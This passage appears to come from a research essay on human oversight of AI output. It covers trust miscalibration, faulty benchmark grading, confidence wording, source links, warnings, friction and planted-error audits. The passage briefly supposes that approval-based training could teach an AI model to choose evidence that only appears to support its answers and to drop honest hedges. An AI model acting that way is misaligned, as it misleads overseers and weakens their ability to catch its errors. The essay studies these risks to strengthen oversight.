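where *L* is 1 after a dangerous encounter and 0 after a harmless one, and *W* is the speed of learning. An animal that flees learns nothing, so its chance of avoiding people stays the same.

After three dangerous encounters, an animal that started with a 50 per cent chance of avoiding people will have a 64 per cent chance if it learns slowly (*W* = 0.1) and a 99.95 per cent chance if it learns fast (*W* = 0.9). The slow learner will still stay near about a third of the people it meets next. The fast learner will meet about 2,000 people, on average, before it stays near one and can learn anything new.

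In one simulation, Goumas and colleagues reduced the share of dangerous people from 80 to 20 per cent. Slow learners adjusted, but fast learners kept avoiding nearly everyone. Fast learners recovered when they could watch other animals meet people safely. The researchers expect that occasionally staying at random would also help.

Fast learning helped in the experiments on recalibration, where people saw the outcome whatever they decided, but it can hurt someone who stops using an AI system after a few bad answers and never sees how its successor performs. Rejecting a single answer is less of a problem, because the person can still compare that answer with the solution they reach without AI. A colleague who keeps using the system can play the part of the other animals in the model.

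People sometimes trust machines too little. Jones and colleagues cite Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) on "algorithm aversion", in which people trust computers less than is rational, and Logg and colleagues (2019) on the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation". In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers persuaded people 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for human advisers. People therefore don't always distrust AI, and whether they do may depend on whether they have seen it fail.

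Correcting a system may make people trust it less. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments in which people gave feedback to a system. When the task had objectively correct answers, giving feedback lowered their trust in the system and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not the system improved in response. This did not happen when the feedback was a matter of opinion. People whose job is to correct AI output may therefore underrate a system that has improved.

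### When the marking is wrong

Outcome feedback can also be wrong, and people then learn to distrust correct answers. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to re-examine answers that six standard tests had marked wrong. On three tests drawn from public sources, the physicists reviewed 152 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed every attempt. They blamed the marking or the question in 148 of them and the model in four. One automatic marker gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the official solution wrote the same value as √6*P*/18.

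On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, GPT-5.6 Sol had a published score of 32 per cent, but it scored 87.5 per cent on the 54 questions that the physicists kept after correcting the faults they found. The two scores do not cover exactly the same questions, but the model also scored 83 per cent on 56 of the original questions before anyone reworded them, so most of the gap came from the marking.

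For four of the six tests, including the three from public sources, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong. The audit therefore shows how often apparent failures were false, but it would have missed wrong answers that the tests had marked right.

A question can also have more than one right answer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. After the final runs, an automated analysis showed that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers' marking key allows for the conventions the agents chose. If the key had held only the expert's version of each answer, correct answers could have been marked wrong.

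Mistakes in marking matter more as models improve. Suppose a reviewer marks 5 per cent of correct answers as wrong and catches every real error. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 answers right, the reviewer marks 430 as wrong, of which 30 (7 per cent) are correct. If a better model gets 980 right, the reviewer marks 69 as wrong, of which 49 (71 per cent) are correct. The reviewer would believe the better model is wrong 6.9 per cent of the time, more than three times its true error rate.

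## Ways to disarm a trap

In trials, people judged AI output most accurately when they could see the evidence and check it quickly. General warnings changed behaviour little, and some kinds of friction made people reject good advice along with bad. Later training may also undo any remedy by making the repaired cue unreliable again, and a warning may lower trust in correct answers as much as in wrong ones.

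### What conservationists do

In *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, Robertson and Blumstein advise managers to first find out which cue attracts the animals. Managers can then make the bad option less attractive or less harmful, or the animals may change how they respond.

Managers can disarm a trap by making it less attractive. Solar panels, like asphalt, polarise light, so water insects lay eggs on them. Horváth and colleagues (2010) added a grid of white lines that do not polarise light, and the panels lost almost all their attraction for three families of insects. Managers can also make a better option more attractive. Street lamps on bridges drew insects away from rivers to the road, but lamps at the base of a bridge kept them near the water, where they could breed.

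Fishing closures that helped African penguins are an example of reducing harm. Young penguins feed in cold water rich in chlorophyll, which used to indicate plenty of sardines and anchovies. Overfishing has removed most of the fish, but the penguins still feed there. Experimental closures improved the survival and condition of chicks and raised population growth by up to 1 per cent a year. The South African population had been shrinking by 5.6 per cent a year, so the closures could slow the decline but not reverse it.

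Robertson and Blumstein give no example of managers retraining animals, and they say escape through learning or evolution is poorly documented. They recommend making traps less attractive and less harmful, partly to give animals time to adapt. Human overseers have an advantage over animals because someone can tell them that a cue is no longer reliable.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

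The counterpart of the white grid for a chatbot that sounds sure when it is not is wording that reflects the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgments from their second experiment in which the wording happened to match that confidence: "not sure" below a lower threshold, "sure" above an upper one, and "somewhat sure" in between. Participants showed better calibration and discrimination in these judgments than they did with the models' default explanations.

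The participants never used a system whose wording was reliable throughout, so the simulation could not show whether they would have learned to rely on it more. The matched wording also did not help them answer more questions correctly, because most lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer. Matched wording should help more when an overseer can look the answer up.

Discrimination improved, so matched wording did more than lower trust across the board. Later training is a bigger threat to matched wording. In the Arena votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed, tentative wording lowered an answer's chance of winning to 48 per cent. Suppose a model hedges 40 per cent of its answers, and a developer trains it on such votes with β = 2. One round multiplies the odds of a hedge by (0.48 / 0.52)², or 0.85, so the share of hedged answers falls to 36 per cent. After ten rounds it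 is 12 per cent, and most of the doubtful answers are no longer hedged. To prevent this, the developer would have to reward accurate confidence separately, using questions with known answers.

### Better answers and better sources

Developers can also make the answers more accurate without changing the cues, which helps even people who never check. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked an early ChatGPT model whether claims were true. Its accuracy rose from 59.5 to 78 per cent when they gave it relevant passages from Wikipedia.

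A more accurate model does not always lead to better decisions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to identify medical conditions. The participants identified fewer of the relevant conditions than the models did alone, and did no better than people using their ordinary resources.

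Good sources can help people make better decisions even when the AI's answer is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system that was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to real and relevant pages, both, or neither. Participants could open the links but not search for themselves. The last two columns average the results for correct and wrong answers.

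| Shown with the answer | Agreement with correct answers | Agreement with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 64 seconds |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 79 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 82 seconds |

Explanations raised agreement with every kind of answer, while sources alone raised agreement with correct answers and lowered it with wrong ones. This addresses the objection about lost trust, though sources added about 20 seconds per question. Participants still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers, partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 37 per cent of the time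 if they opened a source and 24 per cent if they did not, though those who opened sources may have been more careful anyway.

These links led to pages that were mostly accurate. Training on users' votes could undo that, because users in Search Arena favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. To avoid this, a developer would need to reward links only when they support the claim.

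Training can also remove a useful cue by accident. Some of the wrong explanations in the experiment contradicted themselves. One contained both the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants agreed with 70 per cent of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83 per cent of those with consistent ones. In the reading task by Wen and colleagues, training made the model's arguments more consistent without making its answers more correct, which would have hidden this sign of error.

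### Explanations, passages and arguments for both sides

In 2023, Si and colleagues compared aids for checking claims, with 16 people in each group. Each person judged 20 claims that others had written to be hard to verify.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% | not given |
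| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

Explanations were as useful as passages and much faster to use, except when ChatGPT was wrong and convincing. If people kept responding in the same way, explanations would give higher accuracy than passages whenever the model was right more than about 70 per cent of the time. Most current models would easily exceed that on claims like these. But even in 2023, a person who accepted all of ChatGPT's verdicts would have scored 78 per cent, more than the average in either group.

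In another group, ChatGPT argued both for and against the claim. People relied less on its wrong explanations, but were no more accurate overall than those who read the passages. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a similar pattern. People who saw a model's arguments for both answers were more accurate than others when the model's own guess was wrong, but the paper found no evidence that they outperformed the model alone. They presumably rejected some of its correct answers while correcting some of its wrong ones.

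More recent aids make the better option easier to take, as the lamps at the base of the bridge do. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared plain reasoning text with an interactive graph of the same kind of reasoning. People who used the graph judged 85.6 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 73.5 per cent for plain text, and took 58 seconds instead of 65. They were also more likely to find the exact step that was wrong (85 per cent, compared with 66 per cent).

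*PageGuide* (2026) tested a browser extension that shows the evidence for an answer on the web page. The extension raised people's accuracy from 71 to 86 per cent on correct answers and from 60 to 70 per cent on wrong ones. Checking a correct answer took 71 seconds instead of 82, and checking a wrong one took about as long as without the extension. The extension helped people recognise both kinds of answer, which a general warning cannot do.

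Results for AI agents are less clear. *HANSEL* (2026) added interactive evidence to answers from web-browsing agents. Participants finished checking without leaving the interface in half of the trials with this evidence and in 5 per cent of those without it. They also finished faster when they had the evidence. But this analysis covered only trials in which participants reached the correct answer, so it does not show whether they made fewer mistakes.

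*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interface that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence from an aid like this could lead people to stop checking too soon.

Faster checks are worthwhile more often. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time, the ten-minute check in the earlier example is worthwhile only when an error would waste more than 500 minutes. Cutting the check to one minute lowers that threshold to 50 minutes. But the AI system often chooses which evidence these aids display. If developers trained it on whether people approved its answers, it could learn to pick passages that only appear to support them. Showing people the text around each passage gives them some protection.

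### What people like and what helps them

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, tested eight ways of presenting advice. They asked 98 people to judge 40 claims, offered advice on each and told them afterwards whether they were right. One style stated the key fact directly, and another reached it through step-by-step reasoning. Others used probing questions, surrounded the fact with loosely related context, or added deliberate absurdities, such as a baseball player who played underwater ping-pong.

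Overall, accuracy rose from 56 per cent before advice to 72 per cent after it. The direct and step-by-step styles were associated with the largest gains, and the step-by-step style raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points. Participants liked the style with loosely related context best, but its gain of 10 points was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.088). Probing questions took 18 seconds longer than direct advice and produced no significant gain. Confidence rose with every style, including those that did not significantly improve accuracy.

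Adding absurdities raised accuracy by about 18 points, although participants did not rank this style highly. The absurdities may have made them read more carefully. But adding absurdities would be a poor remedy in practice, because participants called the advice untrustworthy.

Sabouri and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. Each style appeared with only one fixed set of five claims, so some styles may have had easier claims than others. The researchers also wrote the advice by hand from correct information, so most of it was sounder than the output an overseer has to guard against. Still, preference training on these participants' rankings would favour a style with no reliable benefit over one that made them more accurate.

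### Warnings and friction

A general warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is easy to add, but Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed evidence that such warnings work. In one of the studies they reviewed, the warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims.

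*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a warning with two stronger kinds of friction. About 400 people answered LSAT logic questions, saw advice that was right half the time, and could then change their answers. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Form of the advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
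| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

Of the three changes, only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice, and none significantly raised the accuracy of people's final answers. Highlighting and implied answers reduced reliance on wrong advice. They also seemed to reduce reliance on correct advice, but that drop could be due to chance.

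The reminder did not have the same benefit in a second task, in which people estimated quantities. When the advice in this task left out the final figure, the share of people who moved their estimates at all towards bad advice fell from 85 to 57 per cent, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91 to 67 per cent. Leaving out the figure nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to the original question. People may also learn to ignore a reminder they see every day, according to the study.

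Lost trust does more harm as models improve, because more of the answers people reject are correct. Suppose a model is right 97 per cent of the time, and a warning makes people reject an extra tenth of its answers, regardless of whether they are correct. For every three wrong answers they newly reject, they also reject 97 correct ones. If they check these answers instead of discarding them, they lose only time, but they could have found as many errors by checking the same number of answers at random.

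Asking people questions that make them stop and think has produced uncertain results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, some considered the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. People who considered assumptions accepted flawed drafts less often than those who considered changed steps, but no group differed significantly from the control group.

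In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the control group. But people were also more accurate on flawed drafts than on sound ones, the opposite of the raw results, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback. If so, the questions about assumptions did help. Participants rated the two kinds of question together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

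### Planted errors, feedback and training

Checks with known answers can show how many errors overseers miss. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the sound ratings. They caught 55 per cent of four-point errors but only 29 per cent of two-point errors. They seldom changed their own ratings in response to the AI, doing so for 21 per cent of its wrong ratings and 17 per cent of its sound ones. In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

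If planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, they also give an estimate of how many real errors there are:

real errors ≈ real errors found / share of planted errors caught.

If a team catches 44 per cent of planted errors and finds 22 real ones, it has probably missed about 28 more. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a planted-error test for scientific work. The reviewer establishes the answer independently, keeps a verified reference, introduces one known error, and compares results under neutral instructions with those under explicit instructions to audit.

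Planted errors can also give overseers the outcome feedback that most of them lack. If one output in 50 contains a planted error and reviewers learn at once whether they caught it, they get this feedback ten times in 500 outputs. In the earlier example, an overseer who checked one output in ten needed 5,000 outputs to find ten real errors. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted kind. The studies of experts and physicians measured how many errors people caught, so they do not establish that practice with planted errors helps people catch more.

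Laboratory evidence strongly supports feedback. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to reject most of an overconfident AI's wrong answers while still accepting 92 per cent of its correct ones, so they had not simply lost trust in it. Feedback also holds up better than other remedies when the AI is trained further, because people who keep seeing outcomes can notice if a repaired cue fails again.

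Training has had smaller effects. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a short workshop with middle-school pupils who used a language model for science problems. Pupils who took the workshop were less likely than others to accept vague prompts, asked more follow-up questions when they encountered one, and judged the answers with more discernment. They did only modestly better on the final task, and both groups still scored low.

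In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, then consulted an AI assistant. Training people to prompt against sycophancy improved the assistant's advice because the assistant copied fewer of their mistakes, though some still carried over. Prompting did little in a study of 16 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. The participants answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with suggested prompts, such as asking it why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, and their confidence rose more often than it fell.

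Specific information looks more promising than general advice. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors and rely on it appropriately in three domains. Such descriptions help overseers focus on the answers most likely to be wrong, but they go out of date. An overseer who learned in 2023 to look for invented court cases would now also need to look for real cases that the AI has misdescribed.
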